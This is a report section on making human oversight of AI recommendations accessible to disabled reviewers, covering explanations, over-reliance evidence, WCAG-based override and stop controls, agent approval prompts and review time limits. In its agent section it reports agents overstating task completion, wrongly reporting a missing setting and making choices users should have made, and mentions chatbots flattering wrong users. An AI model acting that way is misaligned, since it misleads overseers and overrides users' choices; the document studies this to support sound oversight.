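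Pitch alone would not show whether a fact raised or lowered the score, which is essential to an explanation. Direction would show this, along with the rough size of the effect. Neither can convey "irregular income" without words, and a caseworker who has to hear the words may as well hear the numbers too. Non-speech sound is more likely to help with a long series, such as a claimant's score over the past 24 months.

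Sound doesn't suit everyone. In *MAIDR*, Seo, Xia and colleagues (2024) gave 11 blind people charts they could explore through any combination of braille patterns, speech and sound. Most participants started with sound or braille to get the overall shape and then turned to text for details, but one wanted the text first. Another, who had high-pitch hearing loss, learned more from text and braille than from sound. *Open Your Ears and Take a Look* (2024), a review of research on turning data into sound, describes a study in which screen reader users often relied on alternative text to check what they had heard.

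Seo and colleagues also found that spoken values appeared on some participants' braille displays as a message that vanished before they had finished reading it, and did not appear on others' displays at all. The team added a mode that keeps the value on the display. A review screen can avoid the problem by presenting the explanation as ordinary text that stays on the page.

### Why a heatmap is harder to convert

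The software that draws the SHAP chart already has the label "irregular income" and the number 0.35, so it can put them in a sentence without interpreting anything. A Grad-CAM map contains only positions and intensities. A 14 by 14 grid, for example, has 196 unnamed values, and a caseworker who can't see the payslip can't tell what "row 6, column 9: high" refers to.

When a reviewer cannot use a heatmap, a person or another AI model has to name what lies under its bright area, which carries all the risks of image descriptions. The bright area may cover half of a document's total and the corner of a logo. If the description calls this "the total", the caseworker gets a more definite reason than the heatmap supports.

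Documents allow a partial solution because OCR software records the position of every word. The review software could add up the heat over each word and list the highest results, for example "4,800, in the row Total". This ranks the text but omits blank areas, stamps and edges, where there may be signs of tampering. For other images, Choudhury suggests combining heatmaps with tools such as ImageExplorer, which breaks a picture into parts that a user can examine one by one. This is a research proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works for reviewers.

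Even labeled heatmaps take more effort than bar charts. In Seo and colleagues' study, the heatmaps had named rows and columns, such as continents and years, and a single-line braille display showed them row by row at three levels of intensity. The 11 participants gave heatmaps an average usability score of 75.5 out of 100, compared with 81.4 for bar charts. The gap is small for so few people, and only four of them already knew heatmaps, whereas all 11 knew bar charts. A Grad-CAM map would probably do worse because it has no labels.

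### What blind and low-vision people have tested

Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which end users evaluated AI explanations, and found disabled participants in only one. SHAP appeared in 33 of the studies and LIME in 30. Only three studies discussed accessibility, and they focused on colour blindness. One of these three was the study with disabled participants, who reported a visual impairment. It reported that impairment had not biased the results, but gave few details.

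The team then built a prototype around an invented user, Caroline, whom they developed with the Canadian National Institute for the Blind. She is a 45-year-old traffic manager who has been blind since birth and uses a screen reader. In the scenario, an AI system predicts traffic flow and recommends changes to traffic lights, routes and speed limits, and she decides whether to make them. Her role is the same as the benefits caseworker's, so this is the most relevant study of accessible explanations for reviewers.

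The prototype offered simplified and detailed versions of both LIME and SHAP. Six accessibility experts assessed it first and mainly recommended putting a text description beside every explanation. The team also improved the contrast and added keyboard navigation and sound to the detailed SHAP chart. They removed a "negative" label from a LIME chart in which no factor had lowered the prediction. The label could have misled sighted users as well.

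Ten people with sight loss signed up for the user session. Four attended, and one left because of technical difficulties. The findings come from the remaining three people, two of them blind and one with low vision who used a magnifier. All three agreed that the detailed explanations contained more information but the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. For deeper study, participants favoured the detailed version of LIME. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when the screen reader announced the row headers. One participant could not follow the detailed SHAP chart despite its description.

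Peixoto and colleagues call their results preliminary. Three people in a one-hour online session can reveal problems, but they can't establish what blind reviewers in general prefer. The participants, who were not traffic managers, explored the prototype and discussed what Caroline would find difficult or useful. Nobody measured whether an explanation helped them notice a wrong prediction. The written descriptions also differed in content as well as length. Only the one for detailed LIME named the factors and gave their values, while the other three mostly explained how to read the chart. This may be why participants chose detailed LIME for depth.

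An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues, 2024), found only four relevant papers among the 727 it started with. They dealt with support for older people and mental health, access to art, voice assistants, and CAPTCHAs. Only the CAPTCHA paper presented a working system, and it left unclear how the explanations fitted in and whether users had tested them. None of the four was about a professional checking an AI recommendation. The survey concentrated on sight loss, so it can't show how much research exists on explanations for people with cognitive or motor disabilities.

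### Colour, wording and mental effort

The little attention given to accessibility went to colour blindness. This is also the easiest problem to fix in a SHAP chart, because the words "raised" and "lowered" can replace the colours.

Grad-CAM heatmaps need more care because they show importance only through colour. Many use a rainbow scale that runs from dark blue through yellow to dark red. The brightest colours are in the middle, so a caseworker who relies on lightness sees the most and least important areas as similarly dark. A scale that becomes steadily lighter or darker avoids this. Nwokoye and colleagues also favour letting users choose a colour palette, which goes further than the usual dark theme.

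Unclear wording is a problem for far more reviewers than those who cannot use a chart. A model's inputs often have names such as "inc_var_6m", and a chart labelled with them is only technically accessible. "Monthly pay varied between 0 and 4,800 euros" is clearer and gives the caseworker figures to compare with the payslip. The plain version must not add a judgement, as "suspicious income" does by turning a statistical pattern into an accusation.

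Some developers use a language model to write the explanatory sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which general users found these narratives more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. The narratives also greatly improved users' understanding of the model's reasoning. But a fixed sentence template is enough for an explanation that lists only three contributions, and it can't introduce an invented reason.

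A caseworker with dyscalculia may get little from importance scores of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.10 in any format. The sentence "Irregular income was the main reason, and counted for more than the other two facts together" describes their relative importance in words.

Longer explanations also take more effort. Nwokoye and colleagues suggest "minimum viable explanations", the least explanation that produces the best results, because too much information can overload people and reduce trust and understanding. They propose this as a research topic and have no measurements of their own. One of the consumer AI users whom Sakib and colleagues interviewed similarly asked for a short description followed by an option to say "tell me more".

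Sakib and colleagues' participants also strongly preferred asking an AI questions in conversation. One had asked whether a shirt was really red, and the AI corrected its answer to maroon. A caseworker could ask which months counted as irregular. The answer is useful only if the chatbot takes it from the data and contributions behind the score, since a language model can otherwise make up a plausible reason. If the chatbot changes its answer when questioned, that doesn't prove the new answer is correct, because chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong.

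### Explanations and over-reliance

One objection to this work is that explanations may make reviewers worse at their job. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting an AI's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the AI. If a good explanation makes a wrong score more persuasive, giving it to more reviewers could do more harm.

Recent experiments support the objection. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict incomes or school results with the help of GPT-4o. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, but people who read neutral ones followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the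 AI was wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference could easily be chance. The gain therefore came from people agreeing with the AI more often, with no sign that they got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that accuracy was 49.8% after people saw the AI's prediction and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, yet their confidence rose. Earlier findings are more mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites several studies in which explanations improved accuracy, and one in which explanations based on individual inputs tended to increase over-reliance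 when the AI was wrong.

The format of an explanation also matters, so a text version of a chart may affect reviewers differently from the chart itself. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then decided again. Some got no explanation, and others saw the importance of each input as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. Participants spent about four times as long on the text as on a suggestion without an explanation, and they changed their minds most often with text.

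Text explanations were no improvement for people without experience of AI. Those who received them switched to the AI's answer almost as often when their first choice was right and the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when their first choice was wrong and the AI was right (76.7%).

However, wrong suggestions misled people with AI experience in 36.9% of cases with text and 59.0% with bar charts, while they followed correct suggestions about equally often with either. Caseworkers who use an AI system every day may be more like this group, in which case text could even be safer for them than a chart. This evidence is too weak to rely on, because the analysis was exploratory and the percentages come from small subgroups. The evidence on how either format compares with giving no explanation is weaker still, because text and bar charts were tested in a second round with a different AI system.

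None of these experiments tested disabled reviewers, and most used members of the public with no professional knowledge of the task. The benefits caseworker also has evidence that the model never saw, which the participants generally lacked. "Irregular income" may help this caseworker most by showing where to look, in this case the payslip and the letter. It is unknown whether explanations work that way in a real office.

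An office should make the same decision about whether to show AI explanations for all its reviewers, sighted or blind, even if explanations do more harm than good. If a chart misleads people, the office should remove or redesign it for the whole team. If the chart helps, a blind caseworker needs its content as much as anyone. An inaccessible chart is not a safeguard against over-reliance, because nobody chose it for that purpose or checked that it has that effect. It also leaves the blind caseworker unable to discuss the AI's reasons with a colleague or explain them to the claimant.

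Explanations with the same content may not affect reviewers equally, as the different results for text and bar charts suggest. An office that converts its charts therefore has to check whether reviewers still catch errors in each format, even when the conversion is accurate.

Access to the evidence may protect reviewers more than any choice of explanation does. In Spillner and colleagues' data, people who had spent longer on their own first decision were less likely to switch to the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who were more confident before they saw the AI's prediction were less likely to adopt one that conflicted with their own view. These are correlations, and a confident person can also wrongly reject good advice. Still, a caseworker who could not read the payslip has little basis for forming their own view or questioning a fluent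 explanation. If an office can make only the payslip or the chart accessible this month, it should choose the payslip.

### What a short explanation can hide

Blind users want shorter explanations, but reviewers need enough detail to disagree with a flag. The shortest explanation of the 0.82 score is "Main reason: irregular income." A caseworker who has read the letter can answer that reason, but might still accept the flag because the score is so high and there are presumably other reasons for it. The full list shows that one of these is the missing February payslip, which was never issued because the employer paid nothing that month. The late wages explain both the irregular income and the missing payslip, which together account for 0.45 of the 0.62 by which this claim's score exceeds the average.

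Shortening an explanation does the most damage when some facts raise the score and others lower it. Suppose another claim scores 0.60, because two facts raised the score by 0.30 and 0.25 and a steady work record lowered it by 0.15. A list of the top two reasons would only support the AI's flag, and the caseworker would not learn that the work record counted in the claimant's favour. A short version should therefore include the strongest fact on the other side, if there is one, and the combined effect of everything it leaves out.

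Simplifying an explanation can also turn it into a different explanation. In Peixoto and colleagues' prototype, the simplified SHAP chart showed how important each factor was on average, whereas the simplified LIME chart was about a single prediction. An average is easy to understand, but "income is usually the most important factor" gives a caseworker no grounds for contesting an individual score.

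Adding more text to an explanation does not help if reviewers do not read it. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation to see whether participants were reading, and 87% missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with participants' first choice, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their own view. A reviewer who already suspects a claimant may likewise skip a long explanation when the AI agrees, and a screen reader user who stops listening early misses whatever comes last.

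However long they are, SHAP and LIME explanations cover only the inputs that the model used. If the system does not process letters, a claimant's letter will not appear in the chart, list or table, even if it is the reason to override the system's output. The provider has to state separately that the system does not process letters.

A workable compromise is a short first layer with what a reviewer needs to object, and a "More detail" button that opens the full list. For this claim, the first layer could read: "This claim scored 0.82; the average claim scores 0.20. The largest factor was pay of 4,800 euros in May after three months without pay, which raised the score by 0.35. Two other facts raised it by 0.27 in total. No listed fact lowered it. The system did not read the claimant's letter." This takes well under a minute to hear, and sighted caseworkers could use it too.

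## Controls for accepting, overriding, reversing and stopping

The caseworker has now read the payslip and the letter, knows that the AI was reacting to late wages, and wants to release the payment. They need a control they can find and operate, and a sign that it worked. No studies seem to cover disabled professionals using such controls. The closest evidence comes from accessibility standards, from graders and tutors who oversaw AI systems, and from blind people who used AI agents to operate websites and desktop programs.

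### Six things a reviewer may need to do

Accepting the AI's flag is the simplest action. A keyboard user presses Tab until the focus reaches Accept, then presses Enter. A screen reader user can jump to it from a list of buttons and hears "Accept, button". A switch user waits for the highlight to reach Accept and presses the switch once, and a voice user says "click Accept". All of these users depend on WCAG criterion 2.1.1 (Level A), which requires every function to work through a keyboard interface. W3C's *Understanding Guideline 2.1* explains that this rule serves so many people because speech input and many other assistive technologies work by simulating keystrokes.

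Disregarding the score means setting it aside before it influences how the reviewer reads the file, perhaps with a button labelled "Hide AI assessment". If the button comes after the score, a screen reader user hears the score before they can hide it. Hiding the score only visually isn't enough, because a screen reader may still read it from the code. When the button's visible label changes from "Hide" to "Show", its name in the code has to change too, so that voice control users can select it by saying the label they see.

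Overriding usually opens a form. The caseworker has to notice that it has opened, move through the fields and submit it. A caseworker who uses voice input can dictate the reason for the override, but one who uses a switch may have to enter it letter by letter on an on-screen keyboard.

Many programs let people reverse a decision through a small "Undo" message that disappears after a few seconds. A mouse user can click it in time, but a screen reader user may still be listening to the message when it disappears, and a switch user's highlight may reach the button too late. A "Reopen" button in a permanent list of recent decisions works for all of these users, provided the list also shows whether any payment has already gone out.

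Stopping the whole scoring system is rarer and more urgent, so its control should be in the same place on every page, outside the individual case. A keyboard shortcut is quick, and a user can often assign it to a switch. But a single-letter shortcut is risky for people who use speech input, because the software may type a misheard word and trigger it. WCAG 2.1.4 (Level A) requires a way to turn off or change such shortcuts, unless they work only while the relevant control has focus.

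A caseworker who can't halt the system has to escalate the case. Escalation forms often ask for a colleague's name and show suggestions as the user types, which a screen reader may not announce. A plain "Refer to supervisor" button removes the need to search for a name. If the page also gives a contact for help, criterion 3.2.6 (Level A) requires it to stay in the same relative position across pages, which helps people who struggle to remember where it was.

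### How the controls fail

Designers often replace words with icons, such as a tick for Accept and a cross for Override. If the icons have no coded names, a screen reader user hears "button, button" and has to guess which is which. A voice user has no name to speak and must ask the software to number every control on the page. Unnamed icons fail criterion 4.1.2 (Level A), which requires that assistive technology be able to determine each control's name, role and current state. The American Foundation for the Blind finds that most violations come from custom-built controls. An ordinary HTML button containing the word "Override" needs almost no extra work.

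The next failure occurs when the override form opens but the keyboard focus stays on the page behind it, as in the dialog that Ge and colleagues describe. W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* (2014) describes a variant in which the code places the dialog far from the button that opens it, for example at the end of the page, so the caseworker has to tab through everything in between. Both problems fall under criterion 2.4.3 (Level A), which requires a focus order that preserves meaning and operability. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.4.3 Focus Order (Level A)*, a dialog that blocks the rest of the page should take the focus when it opens and return it to the button, or to whatever follows the button, when it closes.

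After a reviewer decides a claim, the button they used may no longer exist, because the claim has left the queue. The University of Arizona recommends moving the focus to the next item when a list item is deleted. On a review screen, the next claim's heading is a safer place for the focus than its Accept button, where a second press of Enter would accept a claim that nobody has read.

Many review screens keep the decision buttons in a bar along the bottom of the window. The bar can cover the field a caseworker has just tabbed into, so sighted keyboard users can't see where they are typing. Criterion 2.4.11 (Level AA) forbids this only when the bar hides the focused item entirely, so a reason box with one line still visible passes.

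Reviewers who get no confirmation after a decision cannot be sure that it went through. A sighted caseworker sees "Saving…" disappear and knows that the system has finished, but a screen reader user needs a message such as "Override recorded, payment released". Criterion 4.1.3 (Level AA) requires the code to mark status messages so that a screen reader can announce them without moving the focus. However, W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* explains that the criterion does not require designers to create messages, so a screen that gives nobody any confirmation can pass. W3C also warns against making an application too "chatty". If a queue announces every new arrival, a reviewer could easily miss the confirmation of their own decision.

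Some queues show claims as cards that the reviewer drags from a "Flagged" column to a "Cleared" one. A reviewer with a hand tremor may drop a card in the wrong column. Criterion 2.5.7 (Level AA) requires an alternative that works without dragging, such as a "Move to" menu on each card. Criterion 2.1.1 separately requires keyboard access. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.1* (2008), the exception to this requirement covers only functions that depend on the path of a movement, as handwriting does. Moving a card depends only on where it ends up, so the exception does not apply.

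Button size is a similar problem. Criterion 2.5.8 (Level AA) sets a minimum of 24 by 24 CSS pixels. A smaller button can pass if a circle 24 pixels across, centred on it, does not overlap another button or the circle around another small button. Two 16-pixel icons with a 4-pixel gap fail because their centres are only 20 pixels apart, but a 10-pixel gap is enough. Buttons that measure the full 24 pixels need no gap, so Accept and Override can sit edge to edge on a conforming screen. W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* gives the example of a retiree with a tremor who hits "Cancel" instead of "Submit" and has to start again; a reviewer who makes the same kind of mistake could put someone's benefits on hold.

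Reason forms can also lose what the caseworker has typed. If the caseworker writes a reason but forgets to choose a code, the page may reload with an error message and an empty box. Under criterion 3.3.7 (Level A), a process that asks again for something the user has already entered must fill it in or offer it for selection, with exceptions for cases such as security. An expired session can also erase the text. Caseworkers who have to retype a reason are likely to write a shorter one, and some will give up and accept the AI's recommendation.

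### Protection against a wrong press

Criterion 3.3.4 (Level AA) seems to be the natural safeguard against a slip. According to NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4*, it covers pages that cause legal commitments or financial transactions "for the user", or that change or delete stored data under the user's control. Such pages must let users do at least one of three things: reverse the submission, correct input errors that the system has found, or review and confirm everything before it becomes final.

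This may not cover a benefits decision, because the user is the caseworker and the person who loses money is the claimant. A tester could argue that the case record is data under the caseworker's control, but an office shouldn't have to rely on that argument. Criterion 3.3.6 (Level AAA) applies the same protection to every page on which users must submit information. An office can adopt it for the decision page without aiming for AAA elsewhere.

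The choice among the options also matters, because checking for input errors would not catch an accidental Accept, which is a valid input. Asking reviewers to confirm the decision, or letting them reverse it, would guard against this mistake.

### Counting the steps

Even when every control works, overriding a recommendation may take more effort than accepting it. Suppose Accept takes effect at one press, while Override opens a form with a menu of reason codes, a box for a written reason and a Submit button. The right code, "Income explained", is eighth in the menu, and the caseworker types a 55-character reason, "Employer paid three months' arrears in May; see letter." The keyboard focus starts just before Accept and moves to the menu when the form opens.

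| Way of working | Accept | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, with a keyboard for text | 1 click | 5 clicks and 55 typed characters |
| Keyboard alone | 2 keystrokes | 14 keystrokes and 55 typed characters |
| Voice | 1 command | 5 commands and a dictated sentence |
| Single switch | 1 press | 5 presses, and about 110 more for the text |

The mouse user clicks Override, the menu, the code, the text box and Submit. The keyboard user needs two Tabs and Enter to open the form, eight presses of the down arrow to reach the code, a Tab to the text box, and another Tab and Enter to submit. Disagreeing with the AI therefore takes four more clicks or twelve more keystrokes than agreeing, not counting the text typed in the box. A screen reader user presses the same keys and also has to listen to the codes. A standard menu that jumps to an entry when the user types its first letter could cut the 14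 keystrokes to seven, but custom menus often lack this feature.

The switch user's figure is for an on-screen keyboard on which one press picks a row and another picks the letter. If each letter takes five seconds, the sentence takes more than four and a half minutes of the six-minute target for the whole case. Word prediction would shorten that, though probably not to the few seconds that dictation takes.

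This difference favours the AI most in doubtful cases. A caseworker who is certain about the arrears will fill in the form, but one who only suspects that the score is wrong, and has more claims waiting, can agree with one press. The same form therefore puts more pressure to agree on a disabled caseworker than on a colleague who uses a mouse. How often this changes a decision is unknown, but an office could find out by shortening the form and checking whether caseworkers override more seeded errors. Targets can make the pressure worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles of oversight that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where performance is measured by the number of cases completed.

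### Friction on both sides

Some obstacles to an override should stay. A second step catches slips, particularly for people who have a tremor or whose voice software mishears them. A written reason lets the claimant and the manager follow the decision, and if twenty overrides all mentioned arrears, the provider could see what its model gets wrong. Agreement needs checking too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting the reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

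A benefits screen could replace Accept and Override with "Hold payment" and "Release payment". Each would open the same short form, with a reason code, an optional note and a Submit button. The caseworker would then decide the claim rather than judge the AI's answer, and neither decision would be quicker than the other.

If most flags are right, requiring a reason code for agreement adds work to most cases, and tired reviewers may choose the same code every time they agree. That is a good reason to keep the form very short and audit some of the agreements, but a weak reason to put all the extra work on reviewers who disagree. A better principle is to put the extra step where the user could lose something. In an example from the UK Home Office's design guidance, saving text brings up a simple alert, while discarding it brings up a dialog that asks for confirmation. By that rule, holding a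 claimant's payment should require confirmation at least as much as releasing it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends another design, "pre-commitment mechanisms", in which people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. If the caseworker has already chosen "Release payment" when the 0.82 appears, switching to the AI's answer takes an extra step, but disagreeing with it doesn't.

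Even when the number of steps is equal, writing a reason is much harder for some people than for others. Making the note optional when a reason code is enough, or letting caseworkers insert saved phrases, would help switch users most.

### What overseers asked for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experienced graders what they would want from an oversight interface. The researchers held four workshops, each with three people from either computer science or psychology. The participants were reviewers in general, not a sample of disabled professionals. In the first session, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. In the second, they built paper mock-ups of a better interface.

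Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, then decided this was inefficient. Their discussions produced four requirements: a clear understanding of their role, insight into what the AI can do and how it decides, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and with the AI itself.

Two of the four groups left out the accept or reject decision for each answer and kept only a button to finish the task. Some participants found that being able to change a grade directly drew them back into grading, so they removed that option. One group proposed asking the AI to re-evaluate instead.

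These ideas make sense for sampling a large pile of grades, but they would be dangerous for benefit claims. If reviewers did not decide each claim, the AI's flag would take effect by default, even on a claim that a screen reader user had never noticed. Asking the AI to reconsider is not an override, because the AI still decides. The workshops also did not measure whether any of the mock-ups helped people catch errors.

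Reviewers who override an AI may feel alone with the consequences, a burden that counting clicks would not measure. One grader who deducted points from answers the AI had given full marks felt personally responsible for the students' loss. Another grader, in a different group, felt safer because the AI shared the responsibility.

Some of the same researchers ran a much longer follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), which followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on how the assistant had behaved. One tutor found the choice between two verdicts too restrictive and wanted finer ones. Another got around it by referring some decisions to the teaching assistants. When the researchers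 added a "Save for later" button, a tutor used it to set conversations aside and discuss them with others. A benefits screen with only two buttons would probably lead to similar workarounds, so it may as well have a built-in way to set a claim aside or refer it.

The tutors' most persistent complaint was that they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. New features, such as an inbox with comments on their feedback and a way to message students, helped a little. The tutors remained uncertain, and this was partly justified, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and the assistant was updated from it only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot make up for a missing link between what overseers do and how the system behaves. For the caseworker, "Override recorded" confirms only that the button worked. The office still has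 to report back on whether anyone has told the provider about the arrears problem.

### When an AI agent acts for the user

An AI agent can click, type and fill in forms itself as well as make recommendations, so the person overseeing it has to approve or stop actions, some of which nobody can undo. If an agent in the benefits office sends a letter or releases money after a prompt that the caseworker never heard, the caseworker can't undo that with a Reopen button.

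*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed work on this with blind users. The researchers first gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week of everyday web tasks. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but only 189 (39%) were right. It failed in 113 cases, and in the other 182 it made a choice that the user should have made, because the request left something out or several options fitted it. For instance, when asked for the cheapest sparkling water, it picked one of several at the same price. Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of such situations, participants had not realised there was more than one option.

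Morae is an agent designed to pause when the user needs to make a choice. At each step, it first takes any actions needed to bring the options into view. If several options fit the request, or the request is incomplete, it collects enough detail for an informed choice, pauses, and builds a small form with labelled buttons and text fields under proper headings. A distinct tone signals that it needs an answer, and other sounds mark clicks, typing and completed actions.

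The team ran Morae and Operator, an agent from OpenAI, on 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause:

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Needed pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Success on tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that needed none | 44.8% | 55.5% |

Morae was thus better at involving the user and worse at proceeding with tasks that needed no input. Ten blind and low-vision people then tried both agents and a simpler one, and all ten preferred Morae. On average, 4.03 of their choices matched their preferences with Morae and 2.98 with Operator, although tasks took longer with Morae (129 seconds against 87). One participant wanted to set how often the agent pauses, and another wanted to know how confident it was.

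These were shopping, calendar and document tasks done with older models, and newer ones probably pause more accurately. But an agent that misses three in ten of the pauses it should make can't be relied on to judge when an irreversible step needs approval. It is safer to have a fixed rule that the agent always stops before it pays, sends or deletes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this "action gating" and suggests offering several options at that point instead of one recommendation to approve or reject.

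There is little research on accessible approval prompts. In the closest recent work, *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built a screen reader interface for following and reviewing an agent's actions. Eight blind people used it for three weeks and gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. Some participants kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the study provides little evidence about approving high-stakes actions. In one case the agent wrongly reported that Word had no custom margin setting. A prompt that relies on the agent's account of what it has done or found may therefore mislead the person giving approval.

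The agent only partly completed about a third of the commands (34%), finishing an average of 68% of the steps those commands required. This matters for the stop button because Article 14 of the AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state", and an agent that stops after releasing a payment but before recording why has not reached one. Whoever presses stop needs a list, in ordinary text, of what the agent has already done and which steps they can still reverse.

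WCAG and the ways people miss prompts suggest that an accessible approval prompt would name the action, the amount and the recipient, and state whether anyone can undo the action. Keyboard focus would move to the prompt's text rather than the Approve button, since a caseworker who is typing when it appears might otherwise approve a payment by pressing the space bar. The agent would wait until someone answers, because a prompt that treats no response as approval after ten seconds gives a screen reader user barely enough time to hear the question.

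Prompts also have to be rare enough for people to read them. Faas and colleagues (2026) draw on a distinction between a person who can correct a system from outside and one who is only a gate in its process, and argue that a gate passed routinely provides no oversight. A caseworker who approves forty harmless steps an hour will soon start approving steps without listening to the full prompt.

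## Time limits, workload and the extra time that assistive technology takes

A caseworker can run out of time even when the file is readable and the buttons work. The benefits office has a target of six minutes per claim, or 70 claims in a 420-minute working day, regardless of how a caseworker reads. Listening to a file through a screen reader, or moving around it at 400% zoom, usually takes longer than glancing over it.

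No study seems to have timed disabled professionals as they review AI recommendations under a quota. The evidence on extra time comes from blind people doing everyday computer tasks. The evidence on haste comes from online volunteers and from reviewers in general, including pathologists, court staff and insurance doctors.

### Timeouts, quotas and deadlines

A review can run out of time in three ways. The system may log the caseworker out, for example after ten minutes without activity. The office may set a quota, such as 70 claims a day. Or a delay may harm someone. For example, if a claim is still waiting when the weekly payment run starts at four o'clock, the claimant goes without money for a week. A developer can change the timeout and a manager can change the quota, but the review team may be unable to move the payment run.

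Under WCAG criterion 2.2.1 (Level A), a screen with a ten-minute limit must let the caseworker do at least one of three things: turn the limit off in advance, lengthen it in advance to as much as 100 minutes (ten times the default), or extend it when a warning appears. The warning must leave at least 20 seconds for a simple response, such as pressing the space bar, and the caseworker must be able to extend the limit at least ten times. Each warning also interrupts a caseworker who is listening to a letter. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* ranks turning the limit off as the most helpful option and requesting more time as the least helpful.

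Inactivity timers can be especially unfair to screen reader users. A screen reader often handles the reading keys without passing them on to the page, so the software may record eight minutes of listening as inactivity. If the session expires, criterion 2.2.5 requires that the user can log back in and continue without losing data, but only at level AAA.

Criterion 2.2.1 exempts three kinds of time limit: those that are a required part of a real-time event, such as an auction, if no alternative is possible; those that are essential, so that extending them would invalidate the activity; and those longer than 20 hours. W3C accepts that some security limits, such as expiring login codes, can be essential, but an ordinary session timeout is not exempt just because it exists for security.

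The criterion does not cover the quota, because it applies only to limits "set by the content itself". If the 70 claims exist only in a manager's spreadsheet, the caseworker can keep a claim open as long as needed, so the screen conforms even if the manager later objects. If the software closed each claim after six minutes, the criterion would apply, and the office could hardly argue that extra time would invalidate the review. A countdown that turns red at six minutes but leaves the claim open probably passes.

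A real deadline may fall under WCAG's real-time exception, but the exception doesn't help the claimant. In one of W3C's examples, a ticket site gives buyers two minutes to confirm a purchase but lets them enter their name and payment details before the two minutes begin. The benefits office could likewise convert the payslip and letter to text before the day of the payment run.

Sometimes even that leaves too little time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write, defend and test software, proposes that an action should wait for human approval only if the time available exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise the action should run only within limits that people have set beforehand. The paper suggests comparing the median review time with the time available. But if nine reviewers need five minutes and a disabled colleague needs nine, the median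 is five, and a seven-minute window seems long enough when it is too short for that colleague. The office should make the comparison for each reviewer, and decide in advance what happens to a claim that nobody has finished reviewing.

### How many claims fit into a day

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that caseworkers have a quota of 70 claims in a seven-hour day. A sighted caseworker who reads each file in four minutes and decides in one finishes in 350 minutes, leaving 70 minutes for harder files and phone calls. A blind caseworker who takes twice as long to read and the same minute to decide spends nine minutes on each claim. That caseworker finishes 46 claims in the day and would need ten and a half hours to finish all 70.

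The caseworker could instead stop at six minutes. With one minute set aside for the decision, they have five minutes to read evidence that takes them eight, so they get through 62.5% of it. If the letter comes last in the file, they never reach it, and the May payment still looks suspicious.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. The sighted colleague's total is 70 × 5 = 350, which is within the 420 available, but the blind caseworker's is 70 × 9 = 630, which exceeds it. The paper argues that when an organisation persistently breaks this condition, its oversight exists in name only.

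Averages can hide this problem too. In a team of nine sighted caseworkers and one blind caseworker, the average time per claim is 5.4 minutes. The team's 700 claims therefore need 3,780 of its 4,200 minutes, so the total looks manageable to the manager even though the blind caseworker has more work than fits in a day.

The assumption that reading takes twice as long is close to a ratio measured for everyday computer tasks. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each did 60 tasks on a Windows computer, such as editing a document or changing a setting. The blind and low-vision group took an average of 211 seconds per task, 2.28 times the sighted group's 92 seconds, and completed fewer tasks successfully (85% against 99%).

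The blind and low-vision participants spent much of the extra time finding things and checking them. Tab and the arrow keys made up 72% of their keystrokes. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking before they acted, and often repeated an action to confirm that it had worked. They tended to lose their place when they switched between programs, and their success rate fell to 66% on the tasks that required the most switching. A review that spreads the payslip, letter and decision form over three programs would probably cause the same problems. A caseworker in a hurry would drop the repeated checks first.

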